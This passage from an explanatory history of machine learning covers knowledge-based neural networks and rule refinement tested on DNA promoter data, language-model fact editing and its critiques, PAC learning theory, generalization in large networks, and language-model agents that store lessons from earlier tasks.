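$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{total} - \text{threshold})}},$$

or about 0.88 for three true conditions and 0.12 for two. The network therefore begins by giving the same answers as the rules.

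KBANN needs an extra step when several rules can establish the same conclusion. For example, an object is graspable if it is narrow and Styrofoam or if it is narrow and ceramic. If a single unit took all three features as inputs and activated when any two were true, it would classify a wide object that was part Styrofoam and part ceramic as graspable. KBANN therefore gives each rule its own unit and connects these units to another unit with a threshold of $v/2 = 2$, which a single true input is enough to exceed.

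KBANN also adds connections with weights close to zero, including some from features that are not in the rules. These connections have almost no effect at first, but training can strengthen them if a feature turns out to be relevant.

#### What training changes

Backpropagation then adjusts all the weights and thresholds, and can make the same repairs as a program that edits rules. If the weight of one of the three conditions falls to 0 and the threshold falls to 6, the network has dropped that condition. If a new connection grows to 4 and the threshold rises to 14, the network has added a condition.

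Training can also make the rule less strict without dropping any particular condition. If the threshold falls from 10 to 7 while the weights stay at 4, any two of the three conditions are enough. Like the rules in SEEK, the result is an "M of N" rule, which applies when at least $M$ of its $N$ conditions are true. Strict if-then rules need a separate rule for each combination, so "any two of three" takes three rules and "any four of six" takes 15.

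Towell and Shavlik had to change the usual training method because their networks began with confident answers. In standard backpropagation, the correction to an output unit depends on its error multiplied by its sensitivity. For an output $a$, the sensitivity is $a(1-a)$, which is tiny when $a$ is close to 0 or 1. If the right answer is 1 and the network gives 0.01, the correction is proportional to

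$$0.99 \times 0.01 \times 0.99 \approx 0.01.$$

A network that is confidently wrong would therefore hardly learn from its mistake. Towell and Shavlik measured error with cross-entropy instead, which cancels the sensitivity and makes this correction more than 100 times as large.

After training, most weights have intermediate values, so the rules the network follows are no longer obvious. Towell and Shavlik (1993), in *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, developed a way to turn a trained network back into rules and found them almost as accurate as the network. However, the extracted rules are not guaranteed to always give the same answers as the network.

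### Testing the methods on DNA

The standard test for these systems was to recognise promoters, which are short stretches of DNA just before a gene where the cell's machinery attaches to begin copying it. The data consist of 106 sequences of 57 letters each, 53 with a promoter and 53 without. The biologist Michiel Noordewier wrote the starting rules from published research. They required particular strings of letters at particular positions, such as TTGACA starting 36 places before the gene. The rules were so strict that they rejected all 106 sequences, including the 53 with promoters, which made their accuracy 50%, the same as guessing.

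The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Molecular Biology (Promoter Gene Sequences)* gives results for several methods. The researchers trained each system on 105 sequences, had it classify the one left out, and repeated this for all 106.

| Method | Errors out of 106 |
|---|---|
| KBANN | 4 |
| Ordinary neural network | 8 |
| A biologist's hand-built method | 12 |
| Nearest neighbour (copies the answer of the most similar sequences) | 13 |
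| ID3 | 19 |

Mooney and Ourston tested EITHER differently, training it on up to 80 sequences and testing it on 26 others. It raised the accuracy of the rules by 35 percentage points, to about 85%, or roughly four errors in the 26 test sequences. ID3 needed over 60 more training sequences than EITHER to reach 75%, so the starting rules helped about as much as 60 extra examples, even though they had not recognised a single promoter. In a similar test by Towell and Shavlik, KBANN was consistently at least five percentage points more accurate than EITHER.

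EITHER's advantage was that people could read its changes. It removed the requirement that the DNA have a certain conformation, or physical shape. Noordewier agreed, explaining that the evidence for the requirement had been weak from the start.

#### RAPTURE: rules with adjustable strengths

RAPTURE, by Jeffrey Mahoney and Mooney, combines training by backpropagation with rules that people can read. Each rule has a certainty factor, a number between −1 and 1 that measures how strongly it supports its conclusion. MYCIN's rules had these too. Two pieces of positive evidence $a$ and $b$ combine as

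$$a + b - ab,$$

so 0.8 and 0.5 together give 0.9.

For the promoter problem, Mahoney and Mooney split each strict rule into several weak ones. A rule that required three letters became three rules, each with a certainty factor of 0.536. If all three letters match, the combined certainty is $1 - 0.464^3 \approx 0.90$. If only two match, it is still about 0.78, where the original rule would have given nothing. RAPTURE adjusts the certainty factors by a form of backpropagation and deletes rules whose strength falls close to zero. If it still gets cases wrong, it adds rules based on the features that best separate them. Because the trained numbers are the strengths of the rules, the result doesn't have to be translated back into rules.

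RAPTURE reached over 90% accuracy on promoters, averaged over 25 divisions of the data, without adding any rules. It appeared slightly more accurate than KBANN, but the KBANN results came from different divisions, so Mahoney and Mooney (1994), in *Comparing Methods for Refining Certainty-Factor Rule-Bases*, could not test whether the difference was significant. They also tried giving RAPTURE all the possible weak connections at the start, as KBANN does. Training on 90 sequences then took nearly five minutes instead of 20 seconds, and the rules were more complicated and slightly less accurate.

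#### How much can 106 sequences show?

With 26 test sequences, a single error changes the accuracy by almost four percentage points. Even KBANN's lead over the ordinary neural network, four errors against eight, is weak evidence. The evidence for KBANN is strongest if the ordinary network misclassified the same four sequences as KBANN and four others, so that the two disagreed on only four. Even then, if neither method were better, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and all four would favour the same method one time in eight. Towell and Shavlik report a statistically significant lead from repeated runs, but those runs reused the same 106 sequences, so they show little about how the methods would do on other DNA.

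The published figures also differ. Mooney and Ourston give KBANN an accuracy of 92% with 105 training sequences, which would mean eight or nine errors instead of four. In their 1994 comparison, Towell and Shavlik counted a sequence as an error only if a system got it wrong in most of 11 trials, which, as they note, always lowers the number of errors.

A bigger problem is that the systems needed to learn very little. Ortega, in *On the Informativeness of the DNA Promoter Sequences Domain Theory*, dropped the conformation requirement and allowed a fixed number of mismatches in each string of letters. With no mismatches allowed, the rules classified 57 of the 106 sequences correctly. This rose to 78 with one mismatch and 99 with two, then fell to 90 with three. Reading the rules less strictly was enough to reach 93% accuracy, about the same as the best learning systems.

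Ortega chose the best number of mismatches by looking at all the data, which inflates the measured accuracy. But when a program chose the number from 85 sequences and Ortega tested it on the other 21, the average accuracy was still 92.5%. Ortega got the idea of loosening the rules this way partly from the results of the learning systems EITHER and KBANN, so they deserve some credit for it. Still, most of the improvement on this famous test seems to come from correcting how strictly the rules applied, and very little from discovering new biology.

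The soybean rules show the same effect. Mooney and Ourston translated them into strict logic, leaving out the weights and the signs that only confirm a diagnosis, and the rules' accuracy fell from 73% to 12.3%. When the program could choose the disease whose rules were closest to being satisfied, accuracy rose to 51% before any learning. Refinement with 100 examples then added 26 points.

Starting rules help most when examples are scarce. On the soybean problem, RAPTURE at first did better than methods without the experts' rules, but this advantage had disappeared by 150 examples. Towell and Shavlik also tested KBANN on a second DNA problem with 3,190 examples. With little training data it did much better than an ordinary network, but with the largest training set it was two percentage points worse. The starting rules for that problem were sparse and may have kept KBANN from finding a better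 solution.

### Editing a fact in a language model

Mooney and Shavlik acknowledge that this research never had the lasting influence of some other work from the 1990s. Large neural networks now acquire most of their knowledge without starting from human-written rules. That knowledge still contains errors and goes out of date, but an expert can't correct it by editing a rule. Retraining a large model for each correction would be expensive, so researchers have tried model editing, which aims to change single facts by altering a small part of the model's weights.

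ROME, an influential early method, appeared in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), by Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues. To locate a fact, they gave a model a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of", which it completed with "Seattle". They added random noise to the model's representation of "Space Needle" so that it no longer produced that answer. They then restored the original signals inside the network one place at a time to see which ones brought "Seattle" back. The most effective places included certain middle layers, at the last word of the subject's name.

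To change a fact, ROME treats one of these layers as a memory that turns an input signal into an output signal. Let $W$ be the layer's weights and $k$ the signal that the subject's name produces. ROME first searches for an output $v$ that would make the model give the new answer. It then changes the weights so that $k$ produces $v$. Leaving out a correction that protects signals common in ordinary text, the new weights are

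$$W' = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{\lVert k\rVert^{2}}.$$

Multiplying $W'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$. For any other signal $q$, the output changes by

$$(v - Wk)\,\frac{k^{\top}q}{\lVert k\rVert^{2}}.$$

If $q$ has nothing in common with $k$, its output stays the same. If the fraction in common is 0.1, its output receives a tenth of the change. The edit can therefore carry over to rewordings of a question about the same subject, but also disturb the outputs for other subjects whose signals are similar.

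Peter Hase and colleagues found in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that locating a fact with Meng's tracing method was almost no help in choosing the best layer to change. Restoring the signal at a layer shows that the layer can carry the fact, but changing another layer may alter the answer just as effectively.

#### Why related facts don't follow

Suppose an edit changes the Eiffel Tower's location to Rome. The model should then stop listing the tower among the sights of Paris and name Italy as the country to visit to see it. But ROME's edit depends on the signal that the words "Eiffel Tower" produce. A question about the sights of Paris doesn't contain those words, so it may barely activate the edited association. Meng and colleagues recognised that such facts work in one direction, so changing both directions takes two edits. The models that learned whom Plato taught but couldn't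 identify Aristotle's teacher had a similar limitation.

Roi Cohen and colleagues tested such consequences with about 5,000 edits in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023). For example, if an edit changes who someone's mother is, the model's answer about that person's maternal grandmother should change too. The editing methods often failed to make the related changes. Stating the new fact in the prompt, without changing the weights, worked better than any of these methods.

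Later tests cast doubt on even the direct edits. In *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025), Wanli Yang and colleagues found that methods with reported success rates of more than 96% succeeded only 38.5% of the time under realistic conditions. The main reason was that earlier tests had supplied parts of the correct answer. For instance, if the new answer was "Los Angeles", a test might insert "Los" regardless of what the model had produced, then check whether the model continued with "Angeles". Such tests also stopped the model after the right number of words, before it could contradict itself. When Yang and colleagues edited the same model repeatedly, the methods failed badly by 1,000 edits.

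*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tested edited models on simple negated questions, and the performance of leading editing methods collapsed. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome might answer "Rome" both when asked where the tower is and when asked where it is not. Such an edit has linked the tower to the word "Rome" without changing the model's stored information about its location. An ordinary test of the new fact would miss this because it only checks whether the model answers "Rome" when asked where the tower is.

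#### Editing rules and editing weights

Correcting an explicit rule also corrects the conclusions that depend on it, because the program derives them again each time. Changing the definition of "graspable" also changes which objects are liftable and which are cups. In Davis's example, one new rule corrected three errors. A language model can reason from a corrected fact in its prompt, but training has also stored many consequences of the old fact separately, and editing one association leaves most of them in place.

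Spreading has its own dangers, since changing one rule in a large set can affect conclusions that nobody was thinking about. EITHER guards against this by rechecking every example before it accepts a change. Nobody has a complete list of what a language model knows, so developers can check an edit only on a sample of questions and may miss damage elsewhere.

These difficulties are a good reason to keep facts that change often outside the model, in documents it can consult. Correcting a fact then means editing text that people can read, and the old version remains available if the correction was wrong. But changing one sentence in a document does not update the others, as it would in a set of rules, so someone has to find every passage that depends on the old fact. Language-model agents that keep notes face the same task.

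## What changed when learning became statistical?

EITHER's repaired rules could fit every example and still reject a real cup. Rules that fit the examples are reliable only if there are enough examples. Statistical learning theory can often give the number needed, because it replaces the vague terms in Simon's definition of learning with mathematical ones.

### Exact versions of Simon's terms

Simon's "same population" becomes a probability distribution $D$, which gives the probability of each case $x$ together with its right answer $y$. Experience becomes a sample of $m$ cases drawn independently from $D$. Performance becomes loss, a number $\ell$ that measures how bad an answer is. In the simplest version, the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.

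A hypothesis $h$ is a rule that the learner might adopt. Its true error is its expected loss, the average over the whole population:

$$R(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\ell(h(x),y)\right].$$

Its training error is its average loss on the sample:

$$\hat R(h) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ell(h(x_i),y_i).$$

The generalization gap, $R(h) - \hat R(h)$, is the true error minus the training error. A program that memorizes its examples and answers "no" to everything else has zero training error, but its true error may be large.

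The training error is a fair estimate of the true error for a rule chosen before anyone looks at the sample. Using the same sample to choose the rule can make this estimate too low. Suppose 1,000 worthless rules each answer ten yes-or-no cases by tossing a coin. Any one of them has a 1 in 1,024 chance of getting all ten right, but the chance that at least one does is about 62%. When this happens, a learner that picks the rule with the lowest training error will choose one with a training error of 0 and a true error of one half.

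### Probably approximately correct learning

Leslie Valiant, a computer scientist at Harvard, worked out what can be guaranteed about a learner despite this problem. In *A Theory of the Learnable* (1984), he counts a program as learned if a machine acquired it by any means other than explicit programming, which is close to the phrase that introductions attribute to Samuel. He also sets a standard for success, later named probably approximately correct (PAC) learning. In its usual form, a learner must produce, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a rule whose true error is at most $\varepsilon$.

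Valiant illustrates the idea with an urn of marbles. Suppose there are ten types in unknown proportions, and we want to have seen types that make up at least 99% of the marbles. By his bound,

$$2 \times 100 \times (10 + \ln 100) \approx 2{,}921$$

draws are enough, with a probability of more than 99%, whatever the proportions are. Any type still missing after so many draws is probably rare, so it will seldom turn up later either. This is why the rule need only be approximately correct. It is only *probably* so because a sample can be unrepresentative through bad luck. If every marble is of a different type, a small sample reveals almost nothing about the rest.

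#### How many examples are enough?

The standard bound for a finite set of hypotheses $H$ takes only a few steps, which Dietterich sets out in a 1990 review of machine learning. Call a hypothesis bad if its true error is more than $\varepsilon$. A bad hypothesis agrees with one random example with probability less than $1-\varepsilon$, and with all $m$ examples with probability less than $(1-\varepsilon)^m$. There are at most $|H|$ bad hypotheses, so the chance that *any* of them fits the whole sample is at most

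$$|H|(1-\varepsilon)^m \le |H|e^{-\varepsilon m}.$$

Requiring this to be no more than $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives

$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln|H| + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

With this many examples, a learner can adopt any hypothesis in $H$ that fits them all.

Take rules that are conjunctions of ten yes-or-no features, such as "light, has a handle and is not made of paper". Each feature can be required to be present, required to be absent or left out, so there are $3^{10} = 59{,}049$ rules. For a true error of at most 10% with 95% confidence, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, and

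$$m \ge 10\,(10.99 + 3.00) \approx 139.8,$$

so 140 examples are enough. The table shows how the number changes if we ask for something different.

| What the learner has to do | Examples that are enough |
|---|---|
| Learn conjunctions of ten features, with 10% error and 95% confidence | 140 |
| The same with 99.5% confidence | 163 |
| The same with 5% error | 280 |
| The same with 20 features | 250 |
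| The same with ten features, but allowing every possible rule | 7,128 |

Greater confidence requires few extra examples. Doubling the number of features multiplies the number of rules by 59,049 but less than doubles the number of examples needed. In the last row, however, the bound requires about seven times as many examples as there are kinds of object, since ten features can describe only 1,024 kinds.

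If the data are noisy, there may be no rule that fits them all. Choosing the rule with the fewest training mistakes is then reliable if the training error is close to the true error for every rule in $H$. By Hoeffding's inequality, 734 examples are enough to keep the two errors within 0.1 of each other for all 59,049 conjunctions, with 95% confidence. With this bound, halving the tolerance quadruples the number of examples.

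The theory that Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis began developing in Moscow in the 1960s extends such results to infinite sets of hypotheses. It measures how flexible the hypotheses are instead of counting them. The VC dimension of a set is the largest number of points that its members can label in every possible way. For example, rules that label points "yes" inside one interval of the number line and "no" outside it can produce all four labellings of two points. They can't label the outer two of three points "yes" and the middle one "no", so their VC dimension is 2. A weighted sum of 16 features, as in Samuel's program, has a VC dimension of 17 when a cut-off separates good positions from bad. The number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to this dimension, and in the PAC framework a learner can succeed for every distribution only if the dimension is finite.

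#### Enough examples can still leave too much computing

Valiant also required the learner to finish in a reasonable time, meaning one that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A learner can easily meet this requirement for conjunctions. It starts with every feature of the first positive example and deletes each one that a later positive example contradicts. This keeps the most specific rule that fits, as LEX did with its set S.

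Dietterich describes a less intuitive case, in which finding a rule that fits the examples is intractable within one set of rules but easy within a larger set that contains it. The larger set requires more examples but gives the learner more acceptable ways to write its answer. Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simplest explanation, can also be intractable to follow. If factoring large numbers is as hard as it appears, no fast method can always find even a nearly simplest logical formula for the data.

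Cryptography gave Valiant another reason to expect narrow limits on what machines can learn. A good cipher is easy to compute, yet an attacker who sees many messages and their encodings can't work out how to encode new ones. Some simple programs are therefore unlearnable in practice. Valiant reasoned that if most simple programs are unlearnable, a teacher would have to divide a complicated concept into simple ones, name them and present them in order, much as a programmer would. This supports the people who wanted machines to be told things, though the machine would still have to learn each simple concept.

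### Why must every learner have a bias?

The last row of the table is an example of a general problem. In *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980), Mitchell argued that if a learner considers every possible rule, it can classify only the cases it has already seen.

Dietterich's example of three objects given to AQ11 shows why a learner needs an inductive bias, something apart from the data that makes it prefer one answer. Each object is big or small, red or black, and square or round, which makes eight possible kinds. The examples label three of these kinds as pretty or not pretty. The other five can be labelled in $2^5 = 32$ ways, all consistent with the examples. The small black square is pretty in 16 of these labellings and not pretty in the other 16, and the same is true of each of the other unseen kinds.

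Dietterich distinguishes two kinds of bias. A restriction bias rules hypotheses out entirely, as when a learner considers only conjunctions. With a preference bias, the learner ranks hypotheses and takes the highest-ranked one that fits. Suppose a learner fixes its ranking before it sees the data, and one of its first 1,000 hypotheses fits 100 examples. The bound then gives the same guarantee of at most 10% error with 95% confidence, however many hypotheses come further down the list. That gives Occam's razor a mathematical basis, but a slightly disappointing one, because the ranking could be by anything. Simple rules deserve trust here because there are few of them, so one is unlikely to fit by chance.

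#### What the no-free-lunch theorems show

David Wolpert proved the best-known version of Mitchell's point in 1996. If every possible way of labelling the cases is equally likely, all learners have the same average error on cases they have not seen. For the eight kinds of object, any method of guessing the five unknown labels gets 2.5 right on average over the 32 possible labellings. AQ11, coin flipping and a learner designed to pick the most complicated rule all get this same average.

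The theorem rules out a learner that is best at everything, but some methods can still be better than others in practice, because the problems people care about are nothing like a random draw from all possible labellings. Almost all of those labellings are lists of unrelated answers that nobody would try to learn. With ten features there are $2^{1024}$ labellings, and fewer than one in eight million can be written in 1,000 bits or less.

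It doesn't contradict the PAC bound either. The bound holds for any labelling, but it guarantees only that a rule from $H$ that fits the sample will probably be good. If the labelling is random, a small $H$ will almost certainly contain no rule that fits the sample, and the learner will detect that it has failed. LEX detected this kind of failure when its version space became empty.

#### Dietterich's leap, revisited

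In 1986 Dietterich could not describe AQ11's conclusion as following from its knowledge. Four years later he called Valiant's definition of learning "a major breakthrough" because it gave a standard for judging such conclusions. The theory specifies how many examples are needed to trust one, and the three examples in AQ11's pretty-objects case are far too few. Dietterich notes that his program, which adds random sentences to its beliefs, isn't learning by Valiant's standard, even if it happens to add a true one.

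The bias enters the mathematics as $\ln|H|$ but remains unexplained, and somebody still has to choose features and hypotheses that suit the subject. The definition also leaves out what a rule represents. Two rules that give the same answers count as equivalent, even if one uses a disease's cause and the other uses a coincidence that holds throughout the population.

### How the field turned to statistics

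Pattern recognition had always used statistics. But according to *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, the symbolic approaches that dominated AI from the 1960s to the 1980s drew nothing from statistics or probability, and neural networks did not initially drive the shift to statistical methods.

The journal *Machine Learning* first appeared in 1986. In an early editorial, *Human and Machine Learning*, Langley (1986) lists three aims for the field: automating the construction of knowledge-intensive systems, finding general principles of intelligence, and explaining how people learn. At the time, most researchers accepted only methods that learned logical rules or decision trees. A decade later, the journal also published work on neural networks, methods that store past cases and compare new ones with them, and methods that learn probabilities.

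Part of the reason was a change in what counted as evidence. Langley (1988), in *Machine Learning as an Experimental Science*, asked researchers to train a program on one set of cases, test it on another and compare it with a simple method. If 90% of the cases belong to one class, a program that always names that class is right 90% of the time, so a learner that scores 91% is not impressive. If 30% of the labels are wrong, a score of 69% is close to the best possible. He also thought that learned rules people could understand were of interest only if performance improved as well.

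Shared data made such tests easy to run. In 1987, David Aha and graduate students at the University of California, Irvine, set up an archive of datasets that later included the soybean and promoter data. Anyone with a new method could then compare its accuracy with published figures in an afternoon. Drummond and Japkowicz recount in *Warning* that a paper without a performance test soon became unthinkable.

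Real data were also noisy, which favoured methods that expect a few examples not to fit. Early programs for learning rules and trees tended to overfit, meaning that they fitted the random quirks of a sample as well as its patterns. One remedy, pruning, removes conditions from a learned rule unless they make a statistically significant difference. Companies with large databases wanted classifiers that could handle noisy data, and they paid for the work.

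### What did the field drop?

Langley (1997), who had helped to bring the change about, complained in *Machine Learning for Intelligent Systems* that the field had broadened its methods but narrowed its tasks. Fifteen years earlier, researchers had done much work on learning to plan, to understand language and to interpret images. By 1997, most were trying to raise accuracy on simple classification or to make reinforcement learning faster at choosing single actions. Even vision specialists, who had once tried to work out an image's edges, surfaces and objects in turn, had begun to label images in one step.

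He preferred work such as CHILL, by John Zelle and Mooney, which learned to parse sentences. It started with overly general rules, used correctly parsed sentences to find where each rule applied wrongly, and learned narrower conditions, much as LEX had done for integrals. Its results were comparable to those of statistical systems. Langley returned to the subject in a 2011 editorial, *The changing science of machine learning*, in which he regretted the loss of problem solving, background knowledge and readable results.

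Drummond and Japkowicz suggest a reason for the last of these. If a paper needs a number to be publishable, researchers will neglect qualities they can't measure, and nobody knew how to measure how good an explanation was. They also point out that gains in accuracy meant less than they seemed to. Robert Holte had shown in 1993 that on many of the shared datasets, elaborate learners did only slightly better than very simple rules.

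#### The case for dropping it

In *Learning and Reasoning*, Dietterich (2003) takes the critics seriously but explains why researchers had preferred systems that go straight from an observation to an answer over systems that learn facts or probabilities and then reason from them.

In his example, a system has learned that a patient with a sore throat has a 20% chance of strep throat, and that missing a case is ten times as serious as a false alarm. Answering "no strep" has an expected loss of $0.2 \times 10 = 2$, and answering "strep" has an expected loss of $0.8 \times 1 = 0.8$, so the system should answer "strep". A system that had only learned to name the most likely diagnosis would answer "no strep", and it would need retraining if the relative seriousness of the two errors changed. Learned facts are also easier for people to read and check.

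However, a system that reasons has to make assumptions about how the world is organised, and when they are wrong, its conclusions can be worse than those of a direct method. Reasoning also takes time, and a direct method can concentrate on the one task that the score measures. The PAC bound implies a statistical obstacle as well. The number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of hypotheses, and a language rich enough for general knowledge has so many hypotheses that examples alone can't narrow them down enough. The older programs used knowledge from experts to narrow them further.

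Results since then have answered much of Langley's complaint, though not in the way he wanted. Language models parse sentences, make plans and describe pictures. Their first and longest stage of training is a classification task, choosing the next word, and they get their background knowledge from the training text. His point about readable results still holds, since a high score is little help to someone who needs to find and correct a mistake in a language model.

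### Networks that can memorize anything

Neural networks also posed a problem for the theory. Dietterich cites a 1989 result by Eric Baum and David Haussler that a network with $W$ weights needs on the order of $W/\varepsilon$ examples, times a logarithmic factor. Dietterich warned that a network too large for its data would easily fit them but do badly on new cases. Modern networks often have far more weights than training examples, yet they still do well on new cases.

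One possible explanation was that training only reaches a small, simple part of what such a network could represent. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They took standard image-recognition networks, some with more than a million weights for 50,000 training images, and replaced the correct labels with random ones, so that the labels no longer had any relation to the images. The networks still fitted the labels almost perfectly, with no change to their size or to the training method, but their test error was no better than chance. When trained on the true labels, the same networks had a low test error.

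*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) points out that if training were confined to simple rules, the random labels should have produced a high *training* error. A set of hypotheses that can fit any labels on the sample has a VC dimension at least as large as the sample, so the classical bounds give no guarantee. The bounds are still correct, because they state conditions that are sufficient for learning but not necessary. But the experiment shows that any explanation of generalization has to involve the data, because the network and its training method were the same in both cases.

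Zhang and colleagues also found that explicit regularization, such as a penalty that keeps weights small, could help but was neither necessary nor sufficient for good results.

#### Soft preferences

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that deep learning doesn't require a new account of generalization. A learner doesn't need a restriction bias if it has a soft bias, which allows every hypothesis but prefers some. For example, a polynomial with more terms than there are data points can fit pure noise. If the fitting procedure penalizes higher powers more heavily, the same polynomial will still follow a smooth curve when the data lie on one. This soft bias is the preference bias of the 1980s. Wilson also shows that simple linear models reproduce several effects that people regard as peculiar to deep networks.

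In benign overfitting, a model fits every training case exactly, including the wrong labels, and still does well on new cases. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) contrasts this with tempered overfitting, where the model remains roughly right everywhere but the wrong labels do some lasting harm. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) explains benign overfitting as noise trapped in directions that don't affect test cases. A simple picture is a curve with a very narrow spike at each mislabelled point, where new points almost never land.

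That leaves the question of why a network tends to reach good solutions. Many researchers have looked for the cause in the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) attributes this tendency to an interaction between the optimizer, the network's design and the shape of the error surface.

#### A learner that chooses at random

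Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, remove the optimizer from the problem. Their imaginary learner picks its weights at random from all the settings, within fixed limits, that fit the training data, without favoring simpler ones. Nobody could run this learner in practice, but they prove that it still generalizes if a much smaller network could also explain the data.

A simplified version of the argument closely follows the derivation of the PAC bound. Suppose that a fraction $V$ of all weight settings gives the right answer everywhere. These always fit the sample. Each bad setting fits it with probability less than $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, so on average the bad settings that survive take up less than that fraction of the whole. The chance of drawing one of them is therefore at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m/V$, and it is no more than $\delta$ if

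$$m \ge \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{V} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}\right).$$

The number of hypotheses has disappeared, and what matters is how much room the good ones take up.

In a large network, the weight settings that do the job can take up a surprising amount of volume. Suppose each layer has 1,000 units but needs only ten. Those ten must be unaffected by the other 990, so the weights leading into them, $10 \times 1{,}000$ in a typical layer, have to be close to particular values. The layer's other 990,000 weights lead into the unneeded units and can be almost anything. Exact values would take up no volume, so Madhow and Wang had to show that being close to them is good enough. For a small network of width $w$ and depth $d$ inside a large one of width $W$ and depth $D$, they find that the error falls roughly as $wdWD/m$.

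This is good evidence that a network's design can supply much of the bias by itself. Optimizers may still contribute, and real training does not sample at random. The bound still grows with the width of the large network, so it would require very many examples for the largest models.

The result extends to data with some wrong labels. If $k$ of the $m$ labels are wrong, the error is at most about $W(wD+k)d/m$, which is tempered when $k$ is a fixed share of the data. The proof adds narrow spikes to the small network to account for the wrong labels, but the network the learner draws need not contain any. When all the labels are random, as in the 2016 experiment, $k$ is close to $m$, so the bound exceeds 1 and guarantees nothing.

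## Do language-model agents improve by recording their experience?

A language-model agent does one task after another, unlike the learner in statistical learning theory, which usually receives a sample, chooses a rule and stops. The weights of the agent's model stay the same throughout, so by default it retains nothing from earlier tasks. Many developers now have their agents write down lessons from finished tasks and read them before later ones. These developers face problems that the builders of rule-learning programs faced in the 1970s, such as how to tell which step caused a failure and how widely a new rule should apply.

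### How a failure becomes a lesson

Allard, Teinturier and colleagues (2026), in *Experiential Reflective Learning for Self-Improving LLM Agents*, describe a simple version of the method. They used Gaia2, a benchmark that simulates a phone with 12 apps. In one task, a user wants the agent to order a craft kit, move a dinner with colleagues to another date, email the guests about the change, and remove saved properties that cost exactly $2,000. The whole loop has six steps, of which their system carries out the first five:

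1. The agent attempts the task. It gives the email tool the guests' names instead of their addresses, and the tool returns an error. The agent then finds the addresses in the contacts app and sends the message.
2. The benchmark checks the run against a reference solution and reports only that it failed.
3. The agent's model reads the record of the run and writes a lesson. When it has only names, it should look up each person's address and check the format before calling the email tool.
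4. The system stores the lesson, along with the task and its outcome.
5. When a new task arrives, another language model scores the stored lessons for relevance and adds the best 20 to the agent's instructions.
6. The system revises or deletes lessons that turn out to be wrong or to conflict with others.

The third step requires credit assignment, and the agent may have got it wrong here. It attributed the failure to the rejected email, although it had recovered from that error and could have made a mistake in one of the other errands. A single verdict on a four-part task doesn't show which part failed. The advice is sensible anyway, so a lesson can be useful even when the diagnosis behind it is doubtful.

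Lessons can also help with tasks that are only partly similar to the ones they came from. In another failed run, the agent tried to move a calendar event by creating a new one but did not delete the original. It recorded that rescheduling takes both steps. When a later task was to replace several wine tastings with events of a different name, the agent cited this lesson and deleted each original after creating the replacement.

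Three systems from 2023 introduced most of these ideas. Reflexion, by Noah Shinn and colleagues, had an agent write a comment on its failed attempt and read it before retrying the task. Voyager, by Guanzhi Wang and colleagues, played Minecraft and saved working code in a library that it could search later. ExpeL, by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, compared successful and failed attempts at training tasks and drew lessons for new tasks. It also had a version of the sixth step, in which the model could edit a lesson or vote it up or down, and the system deleted any lesson whose score fell to zero.

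### Do lessons help with new tasks?

Gaia2's worlds share the same apps but have different contacts, files and events, so an agent can't succeed in a new world by remembering old answers. Allard and colleagues collected lessons from 244 tasks in eight worlds and tested the agent on 76 tasks in two others. Every agent ran on GPT-5-mini.

| What the agent received | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 48.3% |
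| Raw records of earlier runs | 46.4% |
| Lessons gathered by ExpeL's method | 50.9% |
| Relevant lessons from successes and failures | 56.1% |
| Relevant lessons from successes only | 49.9% |
| Relevant lessons from failures only | 58.9% |

The lessons mostly made the agent more reliable. The share of tasks it solved in all three runs rose by about eight to eleven percentage points, while the share it solved at least once rose less. Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared models before and after reinforcement learning.

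These differences are less certain than they look, because with only 76 tasks, chance can easily move a score by a few points. In one series of tests, the agent scored 50.1% with one lesson, 46.7% with two and 53.0% with four, which is hard to explain except as noise. With the final method, twenty lessons gave the best score of the five numbers tried, but the comparison apparently used the same test tasks, which would inflate the result. On a second benchmark, which simulates customer service, lessons raised the success rate only from 36.7% to 38.0%, and lowered it in one of the three kinds of business.

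Two papers from 2025 reported gains of a similar size or larger. ReasoningBank, by Siru Ouyang and colleagues, has a language model judge each run without seeing the right answer, then stores strategies drawn from successes and failures. It raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash on WebArena, a set of tasks on realistic websites, from 40.5% to 48.8%. Agentic Context Engineering (ACE), by Qizheng Zhang and colleagues, keeps a long "playbook" of short entries. It raised the average score on AppWorld, which tests agents on everyday apps, from 42.4% to 59.4%.

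Those figures are hard to compare because they come from different models and benchmarks. In *Use and Disuse*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran both methods and their own system, Hippocam, on the same model. The three tests were household tasks in a text-based world (ALFWorld), simulated science experiments (ScienceWorld), and a stream of questions about diagnosis and the choice of software tools (StreamBench).

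| Test | No memory | ReasoningBank | ACE | Hippocam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (tasks completed) | 78.4% | 85.1% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| ScienceWorld (average progress) | 66.9% | 66.9% | 91.9% | 81.9% |
| StreamBench (correct answers) | 69.0% | 68.3% | 75.0% | 81.7% |

ACE helped on all three tests and ReasoningBank on only one. The researchers had to adapt some competing systems to these benchmarks, which can put those systems at a disadvantage, but ACE still beat Hippocam on the science experiments. StreamBench also gave agents the right answer after every question, which they seldom get in ordinary work.

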